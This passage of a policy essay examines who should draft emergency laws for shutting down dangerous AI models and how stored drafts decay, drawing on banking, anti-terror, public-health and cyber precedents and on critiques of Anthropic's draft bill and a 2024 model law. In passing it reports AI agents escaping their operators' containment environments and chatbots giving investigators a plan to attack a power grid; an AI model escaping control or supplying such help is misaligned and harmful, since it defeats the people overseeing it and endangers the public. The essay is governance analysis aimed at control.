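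On 6 March, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under a doubtful reading of a 1917 statute on trading with the enemy. Congress met on 9 March. House members debated the bill for about 40 minutes without printed copies, the Senate passed it by 73 votes to 7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening. Banks began to reopen four days later, and depositors brought their money back.

The outgoing officials were well suited to the work because they knew which banks were sound and would not be in office to use the new powers. But the bill had a long and probably unintended effect. To resolve doubts about the legality of Roosevelt's order, which had been in force for three days, it approved the closure retrospectively. It also extended the 1917 statute, with no end date, to any national emergency that a president declared. Lyndon Johnson used this extension in 1968 to limit American companies'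 investment abroad, and Congress did not restrict the statute to wartime until 1977, 44 years after the bill passed.

California could make a similar handover in January 2027 if Xavier Becerra keeps some of the officials who wrote Gavin Newsom's recommendations on AI shutdown powers and has them help draft the bill.

### What the Justice Department already wanted in 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department could draw on requests that Congress had refused, including wider wiretapping powers that the Clinton administration had sought after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The department sent Congress a draft eight days after the attacks, and President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October.

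Investigators had useful knowledge of which rules got in their way. But the department would also exercise the powers it was drafting, so it had an incentive to ask for powers it had long wanted, whether or not the attacks had shown a need for them. Congress cut the draft back. Ashcroft's proposal would have let him detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, while the Act required the government to charge them or begin deportation proceedings within seven days.

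The House Judiciary Committee also had a bill ready, a more restrained one that its members from both parties had approved unanimously. But House leaders controlled what reached the floor. They set the committee's bill aside overnight and held the vote on a version closer to the one the administration had negotiated with the Senate.

### A commission with legislators on it

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy against cyberattacks. Four of its fourteen members, including both chairs, were serving legislators, and the others were senior officials and outside experts. The commission published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020, and its staff turned many of them into draft legislation.

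According to gabsherm, this preparation proved useful when a crisis came. Nine months after the report, investigators disclosed the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered government networks through a software update. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and the government carried out roughly 80 per cent of the recommendations over five years.

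The dates only partly fit this account. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into its annual defence bill for 2021, and negotiators had settled that text before the SolarWinds hack became public. The commission's legislators didn't have to wait for a crisis because they could attach their proposals to a bill that Congress passes every year. Supporters of incident reporting failed to get it into the next defence bill, even though a ransomware attack had by then shut down a major fuel pipeline. Congress passed it in March 2022 as part of a spending bill.

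The 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has written detailed rules. The agency did not propose any until April 2024. A commission that drafts an AI reporting requirement should therefore draft the regulations as well as the statute.

### Professors and the anthrax letters

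In October 2001, while somebody was posting letters containing anthrax to journalists and senators, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked a law centre at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to draft a model law on health emergencies. Lawrence Gostin, a Georgetown law professor, led the drafting. His team published a first version on 23 October, less than three weeks after doctors diagnosed the first case, and a revised one on 21 December. They could work that fast because Gostin had already studied the weaknesses of state health laws for years.

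The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act let a governor declare a public health emergency. Officials could then take over medical facilities and supplies, require tests and vaccinations, and isolate people who might spread a disease. The text was written in weeks, but it spread widely. By the centre's own count, legislators in 44 states had introduced bills based on it by July 2006, and 38 states had passed some of its provisions or closely related ones. Some of those 38 states took only a few clauses, so the count doesn't show how many adopted the whole scheme.

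George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, criticised the model law in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002. He thought it defined an emergency too broadly and gave state officials sweeping powers with too little accountability, since it also protected them from lawsuits. He considered bioterrorism mainly a federal matter. He also argued that the drafters had misread the crisis. Doctors had volunteered after the attacks and people had sought treatment, so there was little sign that officials needed to force anyone. He thought coercion might even make people avoid the health authorities. Gostin defended his text by arguing that many old state laws already allowed coercion, with fewer safeguards.

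Annas's point about misreading the crisis applies to AI drafts too. A drafter thinking of Anthropic's compliance in June 2026 might neglect enforcement, while one imagining a defiant company might focus almost entirely on it.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans argued over how long a governor could keep restrictions in place and what a legislature could do about it. In July 2023, the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states to write shared laws, approved the Model Public-Health Emergency Authority Act. The act concentrates on procedure, including how a governor declares an emergency, what reasons the governor must give and how long orders last.

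The Commission normally debates a text at two or more annual meetings, so it works far more slowly than Gostin's team did. That extra care is valuable, but by 2023 many states had already rewritten their emergency powers. For AI, the Commission would be well suited to drafting a model law that states could consider in a quiet year, but it would be too slow to turn to once a crisis had begun.

### Anthropic's draft bill

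On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

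The Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington for the order, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). No other department could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not instruct the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

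Independent evaluators would examine the companies and notify Commerce of any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock expects they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

Much of the criticism was about Anthropic having written the draft. The News International noted that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it, and Tech Times UK reported complaints that it let technology firms dictate an acceptable number of deaths. Hashim thinks it reads like the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Anthropic did have a lot to protect. When it published the policy framework behind the draft in June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to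 sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that a power to halt models needed safeguards against abuse. The draft would not replace export controls, which suggests that Commerce could still send another letter like the one in June. He promised to narrow the clause overriding state laws and accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

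Cimino also said that the thresholds came from California law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, shows that similar figures are common in American bills on frontier models, which define catastrophic risk as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. But California uses its figures to define the dangers that companies must plan for, whether or not they are imminent, while Anthropic used them as a trigger. A company can reasonably plan only for very large disasters, but a government with strong evidence of a coming attack on 40 people would want to stop it.

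Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino had compared the draft to workplace safety law, but Mowshowitz notes that under that law a court can order a temporary halt without giving the employer notice. Anthropic could meet much of this objection by adding a similar clause.

A better defence of company authorship, which Cimino did not make, is that companies know how their models fail, how quickly they can cut off access and what else would stop working if they did. Some of this knowledge shows in Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic's (2026) framework would cover a developer whose models exceed a compute threshold and that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it earns little. The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test would miss such a company. Hashim dislikes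 the draft but prefers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act.

But critics mostly objected to other parts of the text, such as the burden of proof, the role of the court and the limits on state law. A developer has no special knowledge of those parts, and its interests matter most there. Knowing how models work may also not be enough to design a working system of regulation. Most commentators on the federal blueprint that OpenAI released in June asked why OpenAI wrote it, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considered what would make it work. The institute found that the blueprint's obligations, though presented as a list, are really a sequence, with prerequisites that OpenAI had left unstated.

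According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Dario Amodei said in early December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond the intended task, and that he had not read the text himself. He was more closely involved in California's 2024 AI safety bill. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), says he personally wrote several alternative designs for that bill and most of a letter proposing amendments. It also quotes a critic who asked why the head of a private company should be drafting American law.

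One answer is that legislators' offices ask companies for drafts. That explains how a company's text reaches Congress, but it also makes it more worrying that the chief executive had not read this one. In a crisis, a hurried staff member could have copied its emergency clause into a bill, assuming somebody at Anthropic had thought it through.

### A campaign group's bill

ControlAI has written a full bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. According to UnHerd (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. This was progress, since the published draft had named no sponsor, but a British backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

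ControlAI doesn't sell AI, so it doesn't have Anthropic's conflict of interest. But it wants superintelligence banned, and a minister who wanted only the emergency power would have to separate that power from the rest of the bill and check whether it still worked. ControlAI also lacks a ministry's experience of carrying out such orders, which may be why its emergency power could not be used on the day the bill passed.

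Campaigners can keep working on a proposal for years when no minister will take it up, provided their donors stay interested. But a small group may struggle to keep up with a government that has a drafting office, and its allies in the legislature can lose their seats.

### Comparing the authors

| Author | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Access to legislators | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
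| Finance ministry (2008) | Knew the markets and would run the programme | Sought wide discretion for itself | Direct, including to party leaders | Strong; permanent department |
| Outgoing officials (1933) | Knew the condition of the banks | Slight, since they were leaving | Through their successors | Weak; they soon left |
| Justice department (2001) | Knew which rules hindered investigators | Would use the powers it requested | Direct | Strong; could store requests for years |
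| Statutory commission (2020) | Mixed; had officials and outside experts | Some, since officials and industry had seats | Legislators were members | Moderate; needed a successor project |
| Academics (2001) | Strong on law, weaker on operations | Mostly professional reputation | Through state health officials | Moderate; depended on grants |
| Regulated company (2026) | Strong on models and shutdowns | Would be subject to the orders | Good; some offices asked for text | Strong while its business interest lasts |
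| Campaign group (2026) | Knows the risk arguments; less experience of operations | Wants a particular policy | A few supportive members | Depends on donors |

Officials who expect to use a power tend to ask for too much. The Treasury, for example, tried to prevent any court review, and the Justice Department wanted the power to detain people indefinitely. But Anthropic, which expects to be subject to the power it drafted, wrote one that would be hard to use in time.

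On the day of a crisis, a drafter's access to lawmakers matters more than the quality of the draft, and that access can disappear quickly. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources saw a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Thune's position helped, because the majority leader largely decides what the Senate votes on, but he will lose that post when the Democrats take control in January. Anthropic also has access, but that doesn't guarantee agreement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside the company as chilly.

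### Does prepared text decide what passes?

These cases make preparation look more effective than it is, because people remember the prepared texts that passed. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. Within six weeks, Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had written an earlier ban on assault weapons, introduced a new one. The public was shocked, and she knew the subject well and had a finished bill, but the Senate rejected it by 60 votes to 40.

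The wiretapping powers in the PATRIOT Act are an even better test because Congress considered similar requests after two attacks. It refused most of them after the Oklahoma City bombing but accepted many in 2001, when the politics had changed much more than the requests had. Britain, by contrast, passed the Coronavirus Act even though officials had not prepared most of it in advance.

Even in the successful cases, the prepared material determined less of the outcome than gabsherm suggests. The Treasury's memo listed options in 2008, but falling markets determined which one the government used. The professors had done years of research before the anthrax letters arrived, but they had not yet written their model law. Congress passed many of the Solarium Commission's ideas without a crisis, but it did not pass the Commission's reporting duty in 2021, even after two shocks.

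A fair test would list crises and all the drafts that existed when each one started, including those that nobody used. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that a prepared text rarely creates a majority, but can shape the definitions and procedures that members have no time to work out when a majority already wants to act. Those details can last, as the 1933 amendment did.

### Dividing the work

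No single author on this list should write an entire AI emergency bill. The companies are the best source for the technical parts, such as how to stop a model without losing the evidence, how long this takes, and which customers need a backup. They could supply this information in a signed annex that rival companies and government testers check. They should not decide how much proof officials need or whether a company can delay an order by going to court.

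The departments that would issue the orders can explain what they need and test whether the instructions work. They should have less say over appeals and expiry dates, because legislators who don't know which party will hold the powers have a better reason to get those right.

A commission on the Solarium model seems the best place to combine these contributions, with professional legislative drafters turning its decisions into a bill. It would be slower than a company's policy team. LawAI notes that even two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, needed months of intense negotiation to agree on a discussion draft. At least one of the commission's legislators should sit on the committee that would handle the bill, so that someone who understands the text is present when leaders choose which version to put to a vote.

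## How does a stored draft go out of date, and how can it be kept current?

Officials had worked on Britain's influenza bill for about three years when COVID-19 arrived, and most of its clauses were still usable because the law on death certificates and mental health changes slowly. An AI bill stored for three years would fare worse, though some parts would go out of date much faster than others. The definition of the systems that officials may shut down might not last until the next model release, while a 48-hour deadline for appeals could last for decades.

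### How drafts decay

The thresholds in a stored draft usually go out of date first. Drafters use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but the link between the two weakens over time. Developers use more computation each year, so ordinary models cross a threshold meant for exceptional ones. In July 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that no publicly disclosed model was large enough to meet the bill's definition, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. xAI's Grok 3 had probably passed that threshold by February 2025. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

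Politics can make a number outdated even faster. New York's RAISE Act, a 2025 law on frontier models, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Just after the governor signed it, DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, told clients that she had reportedly agreed with legislators to replace that threshold with one based on the developer's revenue.

Agencies change their names or disappear. Kornbluh notes that the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, originally the AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A court would probably forgive an old name, especially if the draft added "or its successor". Abolition is worse, because a duty to consult a body that no longer exists gives a company an easy ground for challenging an order. The name of the technology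 may also change. According to Kornbluh, President Trump has threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make "Super Intelligence" the compulsory term, which would cause confusion in any bill that used the term for something far beyond today's models.

Cross-references break when a legislature changes the statutes that a draft relies on. The AI Kill Switch Act takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law and would enter the Homeland Security Act as section 2220F. If Congress used that number for another section first, somebody would have to renumber the bill, but the conflict would be easy to notice. A reference is more dangerous when the cited provision still exists but its content has changed. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a follow-up bill, repeals article 44-B, which contained the original law, and replaces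 it with a new article 44-B. A draft that cited the article by number would still look correct, but the article would contain different duties from the ones the draft's author had read.

A law that a stored draft relies on can also expire. In February 2026 Congress renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That law protects companies from lawsuits when they share data about threats. An emergency bill that relied on it to get reports from AI companies would have needed checking that autumn, since companies might withhold reports without the protection.

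A draft's remedy can stop working even if its text remains correct. An order could take a hosted model such as Fable 5 offline, but it would achieve much less against a model whose weights the developer has published. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider how companies make weights available when updating the bill's definitions. That could bring more developers within the law, but it would not give the Secretary a way to reach copies of published weights.

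The threat can change too. In August 2026 LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, held an event on AI agent containment failures, in which a system gets out of the environment its operator set for it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious ones in the preceding weeks. A draft from that spring might have assumed that the danger came from customers misusing a finished product, and that every order would go to a company. But the AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Few drafters would have thought to give ministers the power to shut down the state's own tests, though ministers presumably need no statute to do that in their own departments.

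### The 2024 model law in December 2026

The Center for AI Policy's model law is old enough to show several of these problems. The group's launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, describes the group's aim as building a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. In April 2024 the group published its model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined permits for developers, monitoring of AI chips, legal liability and emergency powers. The group's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use part or all of the act.

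Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text clause by clause that month in *RTFB*. By his account, it sorted AI systems into tiers. A system that used fewer than 10²⁴ operations in its final training run was of low concern and faced no restrictions. A system above that line was of medium concern, and its developer had to register the training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 per cent on any listed benchmark, it became of high concern, so the developer had to stop training and report it. A high-concern system needed separate permits for its hardware, training, possession of its weights and deployment.

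Mowshowitz thought the 10²⁴ line too low even in 2024. By December 2026 it would cover models that almost anyone can run. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which came out in April 2025, has about 8 billion parameters and trained on about 36 trillion tokens:

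6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is well over the line, and Qwen3-8B runs on a good laptop. Training at this scale has also become cheap. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁴ operations take roughly 700,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million is about 70 times higher.

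The benchmark test would then move many of these models into the next tier. The word "any" matters more than the choice of benchmarks, because a system that does well on a single test becomes high-concern, even if it does badly on all the others and none of the tests has much to do with weapons or hacking. The leading models of December 2026 would score over 80 per cent on almost any list drawn from the public tests of early 2024, and many small models would do so on at least some tests. When the model law came out, leading models scored under 80 per cent on MATH, a popular set of competition problems, but small open models now score over 90. If the list included a test of that kind, a start-up could need four permits for a harmless maths tutor.

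The law also defined its high-concern tier in words, as any system that had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or that was at or very near the frontier of AI development. This definition has aged much better. It clearly covers the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and probably xAI's Grok, one of the four chatbots that gave government investigators a workable plan for attacking the power grid. It leaves out the maths tutor. It would also cover models that a company has trained but not released, because the permit for training comes before release.

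But the most capable models on the market might still avoid the permit requirement, because the text exempts existing systems. In April 2024 that would have exempted GPT-4 and its contemporaries. If the clause refers to systems that exist when the law takes effect, as such clauses normally do, then passing the same words in December 2026 would exempt the models that had caused the alarm. The exemption might not last long, since companies update their models every few months and a substantial change requires new permits, but a legislature acting in an emergency would want those models covered first.

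### The model law's emergency powers

Section 16 of the model law would let the president declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security. A longer emergency would require Congress to act. The president could suspend permits, stop activities related to frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. These powers don't depend on a compute figure or a benchmark, so in December 2026 they would reach every important American developer, and a developer exempt from permits could still receive an order.

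These powers have survived because they are so broad, but that is not a good reason to draft broadly. They would also work less well now than in 2024. Capable models with published weights are now common, many of them Chinese, and an American president cannot seize every copy. Limiting access to hardware does little to control a model that runs on a laptop. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, had already pointed out that developers might learn to train a frontier model on scattered computers, without the large stock of specialised chips that the bill proposed to monitor.

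A catch-all clause would let the Administrator of a new body, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, take any other action he or she considers necessary against an imminent major security risk. But nobody could use this clause on the first day unless the president could appoint a temporary Administrator, because the Senate would have to confirm the president's nominee.

The other fault is an incorrect cross-reference. Section 6, on making rules, states that nothing in it limits "the emergency powers granted by Section 11", but section 11 deals with appeals and the emergency powers are in section 16. Most likely somebody added sections and didn't update this reference. A court would probably see what the drafters meant, but a company fighting an order could argue that Congress had protected only section 11.

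The top tier, for systems of extremely high concern, had no definition. The new agency would have 12 months from enactment to write one and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment. If Congress passed the text in December 2026, those conditions would be due in June 2029.

The bill required the Administrator to review the thresholds for high concern by 1 September each year and correct any that were inadequate. If Congress had passed it in 2024, three of those reviews would have taken place by now. But the review clause has no effect until the bill is enacted, because the Administrator's position does not exist before then. Until then, keeping the draft current depends entirely on whoever holds it.

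The Center for AI Policy replaced its draft in April 2025 with the Responsible AI Act, which, according to the organisation, renamed the proposed agency and added independent auditors. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the organisation shut down soon afterwards for lack of funding. Both drafts may still be useful to a congressional office, but an office that uses one in a crisis will have to update it without help from the people who wrote it.

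### How often to review a draft

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and says a model can handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months.

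| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| Three months | 0.8 | 1.8-fold |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2-fold |
| One year | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| Two years | 6.7 | 100-fold |

An annual review would therefore find systems that can handle tasks ten times as long as at the last review, and a quarterly review would find systems that can handle tasks not quite twice as long. Updates under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would be much slower. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, officials would have to review the Act's thresholds at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Over two years and 180 days, task length would grow more than 300-fold if the present rate continued.

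This figure measures AI capability, not how quickly a draft law goes out of date. An appeals procedure does not become ten times worse in a year, and a definition in words may not get worse at all. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the figure is weak evidence of whether models can help someone make a pathogen. A threshold can also work for a year and then become outdated in a day, when a developer releases one efficient model.

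The arithmetic does support checking different parts of the draft on different schedules. Every quarter, somebody should check the list of dangers the draft is meant to cover and the parts that depend on what models can do. The parts about courts, penalties and Parliament or Congress need perhaps one check a year, plus another whenever the legislature amends a statute that the draft cites. A quarterly check would usually be short, because in most quarters only a few numbers and names will need changing.

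### What to fix and what to leave open

Diplomats have more experience than legislators of keeping drafts ready for years. In a Chatham House report, Wilkinson and colleagues say a ready-made text should combine a settled core with adjustable modules and rely on existing enforcement bodies. They also want governments to be able to keep adjusting the text afterwards, for example through amendments.

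This advice is useful for maintaining a bill because drafters who follow it must decide which parts to reopen at every review and which to leave alone. In an AI bill, the core would be who may issue an order, what a company must do on receiving it, and how a court reviews it. Thresholds, named agencies and technical measures would belong in the adjustable part. Without this division, people could reargue the whole text whenever a number changes.

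The 2024 model law depended entirely on a new agency. Mowshowitz asked someone with experience of practical politics to read it, without telling them his own view. The reader thought it was professionally drafted, but considered the new agency its most serious mistake because of the work needed to set one up. If a law relies on an existing agency, officials can start at once. The draft must then be updated when that agency's name or powers change, but that is a smaller problem.

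Chatham House gives the example of the American-led draft that preceded the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The draft would have added hydrofluorocarbons to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Negotiators also held informal discussions alongside the official ones so that countries could explore positions without committing to them.

The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted revised versions of the draft over several years, and rival proposals appeared. An early North American version measured cuts against consumption before 2009, whereas the adopted amendment uses the years 2011 to 2013 for developed countries and later years for the rest. The numbers changed, but the basic plan was still a gradual reduction under an existing treaty. This is a good precedent for keeping a draft current but a weak one for emergencies, because no sudden crisis forced governments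 to act in 2016 and they had time to negotiate the final figures.

### Methods of upkeep and their costs

A stored draft needs a named person or office responsible for keeping it current. A lawyer and a technical adviser could probably maintain one bill with a week's work each quarter, but they would have to continue indefinitely. A permanent drafting office or a committee's professional staff would probably outlast an advocacy group, though they answer to politicians who may lose interest. An outside group that holds a draft should at least have an agreement with another organisation to take it over, and should print the date of the last full check on the front page.

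*Fixed and event-driven reviews.* Scheduled reviews ensure that somebody checks the draft even when nothing seems to have happened. Some events should also prompt an earlier review, such as a serious AI incident, the public release of a leading model's weights, an agency reorganisation, or a court ruling on emergency powers. The June 2026 export controls and the containment failures that followed in July would each have prompted one. Too many reviews would tire the draft's owner, who might then treat each one as a formality.

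A version log records what changed, when and why. METR's (2025) model safety framework for AI companies shows how this could look. It is laid out as a comparison between versions, with a key showing which passages come from the EU's AI Act, the European code of practice or California law. It also lists the events that should lead to a new assessment and includes a record of changes. If an emergency bill had the same kind of key, its owner could find every affected passage within minutes of a change in the law. Updating the log is tedious, and people tend to skip it when they are busy, even though the log matters most at those times.

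Drafters can put a number, a date or an agency's name in square brackets to show that somebody must confirm it before the bill goes forward. It is better to fill the bracket with the current recommendation and its date, such as "[10²⁶ operations, as of 1 December 2026]", than to leave it empty and let whoever is on duty in the emergency choose the value. Brackets can also hide a disagreement. If two departments cannot agree on whether the threshold should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, they may both accept a bracket and postpone the argument until the emergency.

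*Separable parts.* Modules also make upkeep easier, because the owner can replace one part without disturbing the others. In its *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy offered to help offices split off a small portion of its bill. The drawback is that each part must repeat its own definitions and procedure, and two versions of the same definition can become inconsistent. The owner can test a part by deleting all the others and checking whether it still works. The emergency clause in ControlAI's bill would fail that test, because it cannot operate until ministers have made regulations under another part.

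*Definitions by function.* A drafter can describe what a system does instead of how much computation went into it. The EU's AI Act treats a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide variety of distinct tasks, as RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* explains. In its July model bill on liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) instead excludes models made and used only for "a single, well-defined task" in a constrained setting. Such wording stays current longer than a computation threshold, but officials must test the model or argue about whether it fits the definition, and companies will dispute the result.

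Exclusions based on a model's purpose also need care. Robins pointed out that a model built for one narrow job might learn a great deal beyond that job. For example, the best way to predict supply and demand could be to model the whole planet. The 2024 model law's list of uses that qualified for a short application form included image generators, which Mowshowitz thought could do alarming things.

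Definitions based on training compute and on performance work better together. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a 2024 analysis of the California bill, explains that an early version covered any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so a developer could not have escaped the law by training more efficiently. The drawback is that fewer and fewer people remember how well a 2024 model of that size performed, and hardly any existed in 2024. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer argue otherwise and allows the European Commission to change the figure.

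*Annual redefinition by an agency.* This method applies only once a bill is law. SB 1047 would have created a state body to revise its thresholds every year, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary a similar duty. An agency that tests models will usually know before legislators do that a threshold is out of date. But writing a rule takes staff and time, and companies will lobby over each rule. The agency may also miss its deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the old definitions would then stay in force, but the duty to maintain a shutdown control would not begin, because the Secretary must create it by rule. Kornbluh suggests writing default rules that take effect automatically when an agency is late, as Congress once did for hazardous waste, and a drafter could easily do the same here.

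*Tabletop exercises.* In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis hour by hour. Chatham House recommends them for learning and for practising how to explain a crisis to the public. To test a draft, the organisers should give officials the actual text, ask them to fill in an order, and have a lawyer play the company that receives it. Whenever someone wants to do something the text doesn't allow, the draft's owner has found a gap. A good exercise takes a day of senior people's time and weeks of preparation, and it tests only the crisis its organisers thought of, as Exercise Cygnus did with influenza. Each new exercise should therefore use a different kind of incident, and someone from outside government should occasionally choose it.

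Software can compare each citation in a bill with the current statute book, and an AI model can also look for undefined terms, contradictory clauses and powers that no official could use on the first day. This costs very little. A current model would very probably find the mistaken reference to section 11 in the 2024 model law. Asking a model for a summary is riskier. Mowshowitz first relied on Google's Gemini for the sections on rulemaking, which it described as balancing flexibility with congressional review, so he saw no reason to read them. A critic then showed that they contained the most contentious wording in the bill. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a lawyer should still ask for the exact words of each doubtful clause and read them.

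Unlike other software, an AI model may be sold by a company that the bill would bind, so it makes sense to run the same check on models from two rival companies. It would also be wise to keep one of them on a government computer, since an emergency order could shut down the service the drafters were using.

### Who may change a definition

The strongest objection to letting an agency redefine a law's terms is that it moves lawmaking out of the legislature. If Congress gives the Secretary power to stop a "covered technology" and also lets the Secretary decide what that is, the Secretary largely decides how far the power extends. Members who voted for a law about a few giant models could find three years later that it applied to thousands of businesses.

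The 2024 model law shows how far drafters can go in letting an agency reissue a cancelled rule. American law lets Congress cancel an agency's rule and bars the agency from issuing one that is "substantially the same". The model law would have treated a rule as different if it changed a single important threshold or consequence by at least 20 per cent. If Congress cancelled a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would cover nearly the same models, or even at 8 × 10²³, which would cover more.

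Another clause barred courts from weakening a rule that tightened a definition unless clear and convincing evidence showed that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Rules that relaxed a definition had no similar protection. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. Mowshowitz defended much of it but agreed that the 20 per cent clause should go. He also doubted that Congress could keep up with AI if it had to approve every change, and little in Congress's record suggests otherwise.

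Courts may settle part of the argument. The US Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, and it requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. The model law was meant to supply that permission in advance. An agency that stretches a vaguer definition risks losing in court, and it might lose during an emergency, when a company has strong reason to challenge the order. So a narrow delegation may be safer for the government as well as the companies.

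A law can limit officials' power to update a number by letting them move it in one direction only. The FRONTIER Act's July version would have let officials raise its thresholds, which can relieve smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper. But it would not have let them lower a threshold to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous, which may be the change an emergency requires.

California kept the decision with legislators. SB 53, the 2025 law that followed the vetoed bill, gives the state's technology department the job of advising them on who should be covered. The California State Assembly (2025) describes this as guidance to keep the law responsive to technological change. This arrangement fully answers the objection, but the old definition stays if legislators ignore the advice.

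A workable compromise for an enacted power would let the agency adjust numbers within a range set in the statute, with each change lapsing unless the legislature confirms it within a year. The lapse matters in the United States because Congress otherwise needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority, to cancel a rule made by the president's own officials. The agency should not be able to change who may issue orders, what those orders may require or how a company appeals, because those are political choices that don't go out of date every few months.

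The objection is much weaker against a standby bill. Whoever maintains the draft can change every definition in it without taking any power from the legislature, because members will vote on the updated text. The danger comes in the last few hours, when a minister's adviser or a committee lawyer confirms the bracketed figures. Raising one of them from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ could exempt half the companies the bill would cover, and few members would notice unless the version log recorded who asked for the change and why.

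## Does keeping a draft secret undermine its legitimacy?

Keeping a draft current is easier when outsiders can read it and report mistakes. Ministers did not publish Britain's influenza bill, so it never had that benefit. In March 2022 the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, a cross-party group, found that this draft, the basis for the Coronavirus Act, had received no scrutiny. According to Wired-Gov's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Covid laws* (2022), the committee recommended that officials prepare new drafts for future emergencies and give them to Parliament to examine before they are needed.

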